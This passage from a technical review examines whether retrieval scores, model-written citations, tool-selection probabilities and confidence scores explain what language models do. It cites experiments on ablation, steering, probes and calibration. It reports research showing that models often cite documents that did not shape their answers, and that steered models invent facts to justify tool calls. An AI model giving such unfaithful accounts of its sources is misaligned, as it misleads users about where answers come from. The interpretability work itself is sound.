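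| QAMPARI (several answers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0–28.0 | 22.0–29.0 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.0–21.0 | 15.0–23.0 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 38.0–41.0 | 38.0–44.0 |

If the two rankings were unrelated, the retriever's top-ranked document would fall outside the generator's top three 70 per cent of the time, so a figure such as 40 per cent is better than chance. Most figures in the table are well below 70 per cent, which means that in most of these systems a highly ranked document was more likely to influence the answer. Rank was still an unreliable guide to which documents influenced any single answer.

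The chance level is slightly uncertain. The paper's definition, read literally with ranks that start at zero, would put it at 60 per cent, but the same counts for the top one document fit the reading that gives 70 per cent. The paper reports how often the top-ranked document was not the most influential and how often the most influential document was not the top-ranked. These are the same event, so the two figures should match. They do in all twelve rows for TREC CAsT and QAMPARI, but they differ in most of the PopQA rows, and the paper does not explain why.

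Llama and Qwen did no better than chance on PopQA, perhaps partly because they could draw on their own knowledge. If a model can answer without documents, all ten influence values are close to zero and small fluctuations decide their order, which pushes both figures towards 70 per cent. In one published example, Qwen was asked who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time". The retriever matched the words "ancient time" and returned passages about Egyptian pharaohs. Qwen replied that the documents did not contain the answer, then correctly named William Blake. Some document still ranks first for influence on that reply, although none supplied the name.

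Results from Xu and colleagues suggest that such cases could be common. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama-3-8B answered 43.5 per cent correctly without documents and 43.8 per cent with passages from Contriever, a widely used retriever. A better retriever raised this to 47.5 per cent. These are averages, so retrieval could have corrected the answers to many questions and spoiled the answers to others. The much smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained far more from the better retriever, rising from 27.4 to 46.8 per cent.

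However, the generators' own knowledge cannot fully explain the PopQA figures, because it would raise them to 70 per cent at most. With 200 questions, the margin of error around 70 is about six points, and all four figures for how often Llama's and Qwen's most influential document ranked low are at or above the top of that margin. Poor retrieval does not obviously explain them either, since the top-ranked document was relevant for 82 to 85 per cent of the questions and Gemma used it much more. Randl and colleagues did not report how the generators performed without documents, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

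The influence measure also adds up a document's effects on every token of the answer, so a document that shapes the wording of a long reply can outrank the one that supplied the fact. To explain a particular claim, it is better to measure influence only on the tokens that state it.

Retrieval scores declined gradually from the first document to the tenth, whereas influence was close to all-or-nothing. In the published examples, a document that mattered had 33 to 45 per cent of the total influence, and the others had at most 15 per cent each. Scores such as 0.84, 0.81 and 0.79 suggest that three documents were nearly equally important, when the generator may have used only one.

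### Comparing retrieval with chance

Retrieval success itself needs a similar correction. Developers often report the share of questions for which at least one relevant document reached the prompt, and this share rises with the number of documents even if a program picks them at random. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure called bits-over-random:

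bits = log₂(observed success rate / random success rate)

random success rate = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, R is how many of them are relevant, K is how many the system retrieves, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each extra bit doubles the success rate relative to chance. If ten books in a library of 1,000 are relevant, a random choice of 20 includes at least one of them 18 per cent of the time, so a librarian whose 20 books always include a relevant one scores 2.45 bits. A librarian who always succeeds with 12 books scores 3.13 bits, because a random choice of 12 would succeed only 11 per cent of the time.

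Two retrievers searched a collection of 11,314 newsgroup posts, of which about 572 were relevant to a typical query. Both succeeded on every query when they returned 100 posts, but random selection would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time, so both scored 0.01 bits. When a language model used the results, its accuracy fell from 66 per cent with ten posts to 50 per cent with 100 for one retriever, and from 68 to 58 per cent for the other, though each figure is based on only 50 questions.

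A retriever can score near zero without choosing at random. The criterion requires only one relevant post, so a perfect retriever that returned 100 relevant posts would also have scored 0.01 bits. The measure shows that this criterion was too easy to distinguish good retrieval from bad.

The logarithm can also make large differences look small. On a benchmark with 8.84 million passages, one system found the relevant passage for 85.7 per cent of questions and another for 98.7 per cent, but their scores differed by only 0.2 bits out of about 13. The score is useful for deciding how many documents to retrieve, but it measures only relevance. A retriever can score many bits above chance even when the documents it returns have no effect on the generator's output.

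### Citations written by the model

Many systems have the generator cite retrieved documents beside its statements. Users may take these citations as a record of where the answer came from, which relevance scores do not provide. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. For example, if a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany from what it learned in training, then attaches a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization and reports that up to 57 per cent of citations in its experiment were unfaithful.

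In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with better controls. A model answered each question from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

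The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a fourth set based on other web pages. The experiment's design ensured that the model would never have cited that passage for that sentence without the added words, so those words account for the whole effect.

In another version of the test, the researchers put the words into a passage they had chosen because the answer already cited it for a different sentence. The answer cited that passage somewhere in every case before the change and in 79 to 90 per cent of cases afterwards. Without the earlier rate as a control, the later one would look like strong evidence of unfaithfulness. The 57 per cent figure from the earlier experiment had no such control. It also counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, and Khan and Bhuyan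 found that the words reappear in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nobody plants them.

Khan and Bhuyan's test shows that superficial word overlap can redirect a citation while the original source is still in the prompt. It does not establish their conclusion that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. The true share could be higher, because a citation that doesn't change may still belong to an answer from memory. It could also be lower, because the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, and a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The researchers acknowledge this second possibility and did not check the flagged cases by hand.

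They also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one scored 3.0 points lower on the web questions. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The agents were given fixed passages instead of searching, so the test doesn't show how they cite in normal use.

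van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple factual questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less inclined to begin a citation. Much depended on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. In a question about the capital of Uganda, the activity at the word "Uganda" carried a signal that the document also mentioned the country, and swapping that activity could restore or remove the tendency to cite. The activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest factors.

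Multiplying the output of the components involved by 1.2 led the model to add more than 90 per cent of the citations it had previously missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were right. Citing is therefore at least partly separate from producing the answer. The experiment covered one model and did not test whether the documents had changed the answers. A matching name is also reasonable evidence that a document is useful, so a citation that depends on one may still often be faithful.

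Citations identify a model's source more reliably when one document has clearly determined the answer. In *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026) planted a false document among five and collected cases in which the model then answered wrongly. Asked to name their main source in these cases, the models picked the false document 73 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. These cases are favourable because the model probably had no other source for the error. When an answer is correct and widely known, a citation is much weaker evidence of where it came from. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which audits the faithfulness of models' legal reasoning, warns against treating the legal citations they write as sufficient evidence of how they reasoned.

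### Measuring influence directly

Several methods measure influence by changing the documents and running the generator again. They differ in cost and in what they measure.

| Method | What it measures | Runs for ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one document at a time | Drop in the answer's probability without each document | 11, including the original |
| ContextCite | Each document's coefficient in a regression on random removals | One per random removal |
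| Exact Shapley values | Each document's average contribution over all subsets | 1,024 |
| Approximate Shapley values (Randl and colleagues) | An estimate of the same | 100 |
| Influence Score (Gerami and colleagues) | Confidence with one document compared with all of them | 21 settings, several generated answers in each |

Removing one document at a time takes the least compute and is the easiest to interpret, but it misses facts that appear in more than one document, which regression and Shapley values can detect. Exact Shapley values for five documents need only 32 runs, so there is little reason to approximate them. All these methods except the Influence Score can use the probability of the original answer, which is much faster than generating a new answer for each run.

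ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses much the same kind of regression as Xu and colleagues' method. Randl and colleagues found it about half as faithful as their own Shapley estimates, but the comparison favoured their method because the test measured each document's effect on each output token, while ContextCite gives each document a single score for the whole answer. The running times were almost the same, with five methods averaging 27 to 32 seconds per question for ten documents, including the time to generate the answer.

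The Influence Score uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question several times. The score for document i is

Iᵢ = H(all documents) − H(document i alone)

where H is semantic entropy. A document scores highly if the model answers consistently when that document is the only one in the prompt. In the experiment with planted documents, the false document had the highest score in 86 per cent of cases. That is only slightly better than asking the model for its main source, which costs one extra answer. With ten documents and ten sampled answers per setting, the Influence Score would need 210.

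The formula also doesn't depend on what the answers are. If the shop's assistant always answers "thirty days" from the policy alone and "fourteen days" from the forum post alone, the entropy is zero in both cases and the two documents get the same score, even though the assistant's actual answer was "fourteen days". The score measures how decisive a document is on its own, which can differ from its influence on the answer the system gave.

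Tests that compare regenerated answers are also less informative when the model can answer the question from memory. Gerami and colleagues asked 16 people whether the original answer was more similar to one generated from the two highest-scoring documents or to one generated from the other three. The judges found it hard to choose on some questions, because the model could answer them without the documents and all the versions were alike.

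### A check for a deployed system

A developer can test whether relevance scores or citations explain a system's answers with five scoring passes per answer. The developer draws about 200 recent answers at random, since a sample made up of complaints would overrepresent failures. For each answer, the developer marks the tokens that state the main claim, keeps the answer fixed, and records the probability of those tokens under five conditions:

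- with the original prompt
- with no documents
- without the top-ranked document
- without the cited document and any others that repeat its claim
- without a random selection of the other documents, matched to the cited group in number and length

If the claim is almost as probable with no documents, the generator could have made it without them, and neither the ranking nor the citation explains why it did. Many systems instruct the model to refuse when the documents lack the answer. That instruction would itself lower the claim's probability in the no-document prompt, so the developer should remove it from both prompts for this comparison.

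Among the remaining answers, removing the cited group should lower the probability more than removing the random group. If it doesn't, the citations are poor evidence of influence. The fair comparison for the top-ranked document is a single random document of similar length. This takes a sixth pass whenever the cited group contains more than one document. With 200 answers, a finding that the cited document mattered more in 60 per cent of cases has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

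When a provider does not expose token probabilities, the developer can change the fact in the cited document, for example from fourteen days to twenty, and generate the answer again. If the new answer is "twenty days", that part of the answer depends on the document. The developer should also change any copies of the fact, and run the unedited prompt several times because answers can vary by chance.

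Deleting a document from the prompt also differs from deleting it from the collection. When a document is deleted from the collection, the retriever replaces it with the next-ranked one, just as a router replaces a masked expert. A shop that wants to know why its assistant said "fourteen days" would delete the forum post from the prompt. To learn what the assistant will tell customers once the post is taken down, it would delete the post from the collection and run the retriever again.

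## Tool-selection probabilities in agents

A relevance score is computed before the language model starts, whereas a tool's probability comes from the model itself as it writes the call. The surrounding program uses these probabilities to pick tokens, so they determine which tool runs. They don't show what made one tool more probable than another. By changing prompts, researchers have found some sensible causes, but also some that few people would accept as reasons, such as a tool's position in the list.

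### Scoring names of different lengths

Suppose an agent has two tools, search, which the model writes as one token, and check_order_status, which it writes as four. The log-probabilities of those four tokens add up to −1.6.

| | search | check_order_status |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the name | 1 | 4 |
| Total log-probability | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Probability of the whole name | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Share after softmax over the totals | 0.67 | 0.33 |
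| Average log-probability per token | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Share after softmax over the averages | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The two methods rank the tools differently. The totals match the model's behaviour, because sampling from it produces "search" about twice as often as the longer name. Averaging favours long names whose later tokens are predictable. After "check_order", for example, the token "_status" may be almost certain, which raises the average.

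The two names have a combined probability of 0.61, so both shares also leave out the 0.39 that belongs to other continuations, which might include answering without a tool. Similarly, a log that records a name's probability only after the model has begun a call leaves out how likely the model was to make a call at all. If the model was equally likely to call a tool or reply in plain text, a name with a probability of 0.98 once the call has begun has an overall probability of only 0.49.

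The scoring method also affects how well a tool's score predicts mistakes. Wu and colleagues tried several methods on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. The gap between the scores of the top two candidates' first tokens identified wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, depending on the model. The gap between the total log-probabilities of their full names reached 0.84 to 0.89, but scoring every name took more than twice as long as processing the prompt. These figures are rough because each model made only 10 to 19 errors. The benchmark also put the first-token method at a disadvantage, because the models' first output token was rarely part of a tool name.

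### Choices without a tool list

A model may favour a tool because of habits from training. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this by removing the tool list. They gave six models 300 requests, had each model write a call ten times per request, and recorded the share of calls that used the most common tool name. This share, which they call the selection prior, averaged 0.61 to 0.78 across the models.

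A strong prior for a particular tool can be harmless. Most programmers would also guess get_weather for a request about tomorrow's forecast, and if the list contains a tool with that name, the call will be right whether the model relied on the list or on its prior. To distinguish the two, Qi and colleagues replaced the expected tool with an equivalent one that had a different name and description. Errors stayed low when the list matched the model's prior, but otherwise rose with the strength of the prior, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.72.

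In a larger test, replacing the correct tool with a differently named equivalent increased how often the model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool, from 22.7 to 50.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 19.4 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen-3.5-9B. For four stronger models, the rate rose from 3.9–8.6 per cent to 19.6–31.4 per cent. Some of this increase may have occurred because the new names described the tools less well than the conventional ones. But that would not obviously explain why errors rose with the prior, so habit probably contributed.

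Qi and colleagues could also detect when the list contradicted the habit by training probes, simple classifiers that read the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Among requests with such a conflict, the probe's score predicted wrong selections with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate was 19.6 per cent in the fifth of requests with the lowest scores and 81.2 per cent in the fifth with the highest.

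### The decision to call a tool at all

In some models a tool call begins with a special token, so the probability of that token measures the decision to make a call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used this to study Qwen3-8B. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb. The model called its tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb made this difference, so the pairs show that one word can change the decision, but not how often it does.

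Requests with neutral wording also had an average call probability of 0.85, compared with 0.004 for requests with verbs like "discuss", so the model did not need the word "write" to make a call. Gong and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt and found that the tendency to call came mainly from the format template, the text that shows the model how to write a call. Without the template, the model almost never called a tool. With the template but no tool descriptions or role instructions, it nearly always did, whatever the verb. The template made calling a tool the default, which verbs such as "discuss" suppressed. Someone who saw only a logged probability of 0.85 could not tell that it came mainly from the template.

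They also averaged the difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of request to get a vector they could add to or subtract from the hidden state. On the paired coding requests, doing so reversed the model's decisions. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting the vector stopped 36.7 per cent of calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0 per cent of turns where the model had replied in text. A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5 per cent. The hidden state therefore influences the decision in realistic conversations too, though less completely than in the prompts the researchers used to derive the vector.

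### Order, names and parameters

If two tools do the same job, a preference between them must come from something other than what they can do. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as competing weather services. They ran 100 requests per group and rotated the list so that each tool appeared in each position. They then measured how far the choices were from an even split using the total variation distance,

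TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to option i and qᵢ is its share in the comparison, here one fifth. The distance is the share of calls that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. With five tools, it is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if one tool gets every call. Across seven models, the average distance was 0.25 to 0.37 for tools and 0.17 to 0.50 for list positions. Models tended to rely on position when no tool in the group stood out.

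To look for causes, Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled parts of the tool list. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the descriptions of the tools and their parameters shifted the choices by 0.45 on average, while scrambling only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request, but all the features they measured together explained less than 40 per cent of the variation. Some of the rest may come from training. When they trained Qwen3-8B further on text about one tool, that tool's share of calls rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent on identical prompts.

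*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B two tools with the same function, description and arguments, and both models used the first more often. Newer models have the same bias. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, every model called the first one in 92 to 100 per cent of trials. The study counted calls and did not record token probabilities, but a model that behaves this way will usually give the first tool a high probability, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the tool suits the task.

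Position mattered much less when the tools differed in a way that affected the request. In one test, renaming an email tool's "to" parameter to "recipient_id" cut the tool's share of calls to between 1 and 10 per cent against an otherwise identical competitor, while renaming it to "receiver" left the tool with 35 to 51 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies an identification number, whereas the request supplied an email address. Adding the same explanation of the parameter to both tools removed the drop, which supports this. When a request included sending a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models called that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

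Li and colleagues found that changes to parameters had the largest effects of any they tested, whereas Blankenstein and colleagues found in *BiasBusters* that such changes had the smallest. But Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled only the parameters' descriptions, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

The other tools on the list also affect which one a model picks. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1 per cent of the time when they adapted the length of the list to the request, and 87.1 per cent when they always showed five tools. When the right tool was on the list but the search system had not ranked it first, the figures were 76.8 and 60.9 per cent.

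### Attention to the right tool

Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, tested whether agents call the wrong tool because they overlook the right one in a long list. Three small models attempted 900 BFCL tasks and failed 198. For each failure, Chen added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to each tool's definition. The right tool had the most attention in 80 per cent of failures, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance. The tool that the model wrongly chose had more attention than the right one in only 10 per cent of failures.

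In at least 80 per cent of these failures, the model chose a tool other than the one with the most attention, which counts against reading attention as the reason for the choice. Attention still contained information about which tool was correct. When a model was uncertain, switching to whichever of its top three candidates had the most attention raised accuracy from 78.0 to 89.9 per cent. That gain came from scoring tool names alone. When the models received the same recommendation as a hint and wrote complete calls with arguments, the gain was 1.8 points and could have been chance.

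Chen then tried to correct the failures with changes to the prompt, to the model's internal state and to its output:

| Change | Failures corrected (%) | Correct choices spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the right tool first | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Listing the right tool twice | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Raising the output score of its name | 59.1 | 0.0 |
| Raising attention to its definition | 90.9 | 2.7 |
| Adding a steering vector to the hidden state | 90.9 | 1.9 |

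The prompt changes corrected at most 23 per cent of failures, compared with 59 to 91 per cent for the other interventions. Chen concludes that the models' internal state already represented the right tool, and that the error occurred when that state was turned into a choice. But the successful interventions all pushed the model towards a tool the experimenter knew was right, and a strong enough push can produce almost any call. Wu and colleagues, for example, switched 56 to 78 per cent of calls to target tools that mostly didn't suit the request. Chen's prompt changes were also mild, because they did not rewrite descriptions or parameters.

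Chen also points out that raising attention and steering the hidden state corrected largely the same failures. Of the failures corrected by at least one of the two, 87% were corrected by both, but two unrelated interventions with these success rates would produce an overlap of about 83%.

Many of the failures also depended on Chen's scoring method, which ranked names by average log-probability per token and favoured the four-token name in the earlier example. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool in 92.9 per cent of the 900 tasks and failed in about 64, so at least 134 of the 198 failures occurred only under the experiment's scoring. The increase in attention that corrected 90.9 per cent of failures was also extreme, multiplying the weights by about 3,000 before normalisation. It reduced the share of freely written calls with the right name to 20 per cent.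 A much smaller increase corrected 67 per cent of the wrong names in those calls and made 4 per cent of the right ones wrong.

Attention predicted success less well before the model chose a tool than after. On tasks that Chen constructed, the gap between attention to the right tool and average attention to the others predicted success with an AUROC of 0.603 at the end of the prompt and 0.751 while the model wrote the call. On BFCL the figures were 0.787 and 0.893. A model that is already writing a weather request is likely to attend to the weather tool's definition, so the later figures partly reflect the choice itself. Leaving out the tokens of the tool's name lowered the later BFCL figure only to 0.877, but the arguments that follow the name also depend on the choice. Both measurements require knowing the right tool in advance, so neither could detect errors in a working agent.

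Chen says that the objection from the 2019 dispute over attention does not apply "because we *manipulate* it". The manipulation shows that attention can be used to steer a choice, but not that the weights a model computes on its own explain its output, which was the subject of the dispute. Chen also reduced attention to the right tool's definition almost to zero, and the model then chose that tool about as often as it would by chance. This shows that the model needs the definition, which deleting the definition would also show. An experimenter could test unaltered attention by reducing the attention each tool received by the same small proportion and checking whether the tools with the most attention lost the most probability.

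### Confidence in the call and confidence in the answer

An agent can choose the right tool and still give a wrong answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, argue that a single confidence score is too coarse for an agent, whose uncertainty comes from its tools and environment as well as from the model. An agent can even be underconfident that a tool call is needed and overconfident in its final answer. Suppose a shop's assistant receives 100 questions about deliveries, and 90 of them require checking the order database. The assistant's average probability of making a call is 0.60, which is 30 points below the share of questions that need one. Its average confidence in its answers is 0.95, which is 25 points too high, because many of the records are out of date and only 70 answers are right. A dashboard that averaged the two confidences would hide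 both errors, since it would show 0.78, close to 0.80, the average of the two actual rates.

The errors can differ like this because the two numbers have different causes. The call probability is computed before the tool returns anything, and depends on the request and the prompt, including the format template. The answer's confidence also depends on what the tool returned, and the model can copy a clear but outdated record as easily as a correct one. Errors in confidence may also depend on the type of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) tests this by comparing search, which returns noisy information, with a code interpreter, which gives deterministic feedback.

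The model's internal layers can give a better estimate of whether a tool call is correct than its output probabilities. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) worked out what each layer would have written if it had been the last, compared each result with the actual call, and trained a classifier on the similarities. The classifier's confidence estimates were at least as well calibrated as those of the methods they compared it with, and led to better decisions about whether to carry out a call.

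A model may also assign high probability to a tool call that contributes nothing to the answer. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* measures a tool's contribution with an ablation score. On a purpose-built benchmark with 15 tools, keeping only the tools that scored highest for each type of task improved accuracy by 3.8 to 25.0 points across eight models. Choosing tools by how well their descriptions matched the request did much worse, even though *BiasBusters* found that a close match makes models more likely to call a tool.

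### Reasoning before the call

Many agents write out their reasoning first, and by the time they reach the call, that text often names the tool. The probability at the call is then close to 1 for whichever tool the reasoning favoured. To find how strongly the model prefers a tool given only the prompt, a tester has to average over the reasoning it might have written:

P(tool | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) · P(tool | prompt, reasoning)

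Suppose a model is given the same request many times. In its reasoning, it decides on the calculator in 60 per cent of runs and on search in the other 40 per cent, and it then calls the tool it decided on with a probability of 0.99. The log of each run will show a probability of about 0.99 for one of the two tools, although the model picks the calculator in only about 60 per cent of runs. In such cases the logged probability does little more than record a choice the model already made in its reasoning.

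A model may choose whether to call a tool before it starts reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on the hidden states of two reasoning models just before the models wrote their first word. The probes predicted whether the model would eventually call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks tested. Their predictions also agreed more than 80 per cent of the time with those of probes at the end of the reasoning.

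Such accuracy could arise because the request alone often reveals whether a tool is needed. Wu and colleagues found that a text encoder given only the request identified the required tool about as well as the language model's hidden state did. They then shuffled the tool list and examined the requests for which this changed the model's call, since the request alone could not predict the change. For Gemma 3 4B, the hidden state matched the call made under the same order 172 times and the call made under the other order 75 times. For Qwen 3 4B, it matched each call 76 times, no better than guessing. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also uses hidden states from before the reply begins, but its probe predicts whether the task needs a tool, which can differ from whether the model will call one.

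Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried to change models' decisions by adding or subtracting a vector derived from the early hidden states. This reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while an unrelated vector reversed none. The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. One model had only a tool for setting the volume, and when a user asked for a song, it correctly replied that it could not play music. After the intervention, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of this model's newly induced calls, and 53 of these came with invented facts, values or user intentions.

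These results show that the vector influences both the decision and the reasoning. They don't establish that the model had decided before it began to reason, because the researchers kept applying the vector while the model wrote. Other experiments also suggest that the timing of the decision varies. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, probes did no better than a predictor based on the text alone until three quarters of the way through the reasoning (AUROC 0.64 to 0.68), but they reached 0.976 by the end.

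Being able to decode a tool's name from a model's hidden state is also weaker evidence of a decision than it seems. Just before the model writes the name, its hidden state has to contain the information needed to write it, even if the model is only considering the tool and will reject it in the next sentence. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that probes placed just before a model mentioned a possible answer were often much better at identifying the answer about to be mentioned than the final answer, though in one setting the final answer was easier to decode.

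### A check for a deployed agent

A developer can find out what a tool choice depends on by removing, renaming and reordering tools, and comparing how far each change moves the choices. Suppose an agent usually calls tool A for a certain kind of request, and tools B and C could also do the job:

| Tool list | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Shift (total variation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with A first | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | – |
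| A renamed | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| A moved to the end | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Here the name hardly matters and the position matters a lot, so A's share of 0.90 is poor evidence that the model chose it for being more suitable. A large shift after renaming could have come from habit or from the meaning of the name. Trying several new names that describe the tool equally well helps to separate the two. Because a new name may have a different number of tokens, the developer should compare the total log-probabilities of full names or count the calls.

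When A is removed from the list, the useful measure is how often the model still writes A's name, because A's share would fall to zero in an agent that followed the list perfectly. Continued use of the name indicates a strong prior. If B takes over all of A's calls and the agent's answers stay the same, the two tools are interchangeable for this purpose, and the model may have preferred A for a trivial reason.

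Choices also vary by chance. If a model picks each of two tools half the time, the share of runs that pick a given tool will differ by about 0.13 on average between two batches of 20 runs with the same prompt, so the developer should first measure the shift between batches of unmodified runs. A request that only one tool can satisfy, like the email with a second recipient, makes a good positive control. The agent must write new reasoning for every version of the list, because if the developer keeps the old reasoning, which already names A, the agent will probably call A again, hiding the effect of the change.

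## Confidence scores

A model uses token probabilities to choose each word of an answer, just as it does to choose a tool's name, and token-probability confidence summarises them in one number. People usually read that number as a forecast of whether the answer is right. Researchers can test the forecast against known answers without altering the model, but they have to intervene on the model to find out whether confidence also affects what it does, such as whether it answers or declines.

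### Calibration and ranking

The standard measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, n is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's average confidence and its share of right answers. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

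A low ECE does not mean that a score can pick out mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports its overall accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right:

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 for right answers, 0.85 for wrong ones | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1 |

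The second score is badly calibrated, because answers with a confidence of 0.85 are always wrong. But rejecting every answer with a second score below 0.9 catches all the mistakes, while the first score doesn't help identify them.

Temperature scaling is a common way to repair calibration. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

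The tester picks the temperature T that gives the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions with known answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that 4.1 worked best for GPT-4o. If a question has two options whose logits differ by 4, the leading option has a raw probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.98. At a temperature of 4.1, the logit gap shrinks to 4 / 4.1 = 0.98 and the probability falls to 0.73. The best temperature for DeepSeek-V3 was 29.3, which would lower the same raw probability from 0.98 to 0.53.

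With two options, a larger logit gap means a higher probability at any temperature, so temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of answers or the AUROC. With more options it can change both, although Kumaran and colleagues assume otherwise for their four-option questions. Suppose that on one question the runner-up's logit is 0.8 below the leader's and the other two are 15 below, while on another question all three are 2 below. The leaders have raw probabilities of 0.69 and 0.71. At a temperature of 4.1 these become 0.53 and 0.35, so the order reverses.

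### Token probabilities against stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues measured both forms of confidence on 1,000 difficult factual questions. After each answer, they showed the model its choice and asked it to rate the chance that it was right on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

| Model | ECE, raw token probability | ECE after scaling | ECE, stated | AUROC, token (scaled) | AUROC, stated |
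|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.241 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.159 | 0.681 | 0.559 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.187 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

Raw token probabilities were poorly calibrated in all four models, and scaling removed most of the calibration error. Stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When the researchers replaced each of GPT-4o's ratings with the accuracy they had observed for that rating on other questions, the ratings became almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.001, but their AUROC stayed at 0.546, so they were still almost useless for finding mistakes.

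The ranking figures call for some caution. For GPT-4o, the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.90 alongside the fitted temperature, which differs from 0.746 by far more than chance would produce between two samples of 1,000 questions.

Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four sets of questions, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set. They computed the token probability of the same answer twice, once after the question alone and once after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability.

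| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two token scores have nearly the same ECE for opposite reasons. The average confidence was 0.149 after the bare question, which was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 0.732 after the original prompt, which was too high in all 20. ECE doesn't measure the direction of an error, so readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the ECE.

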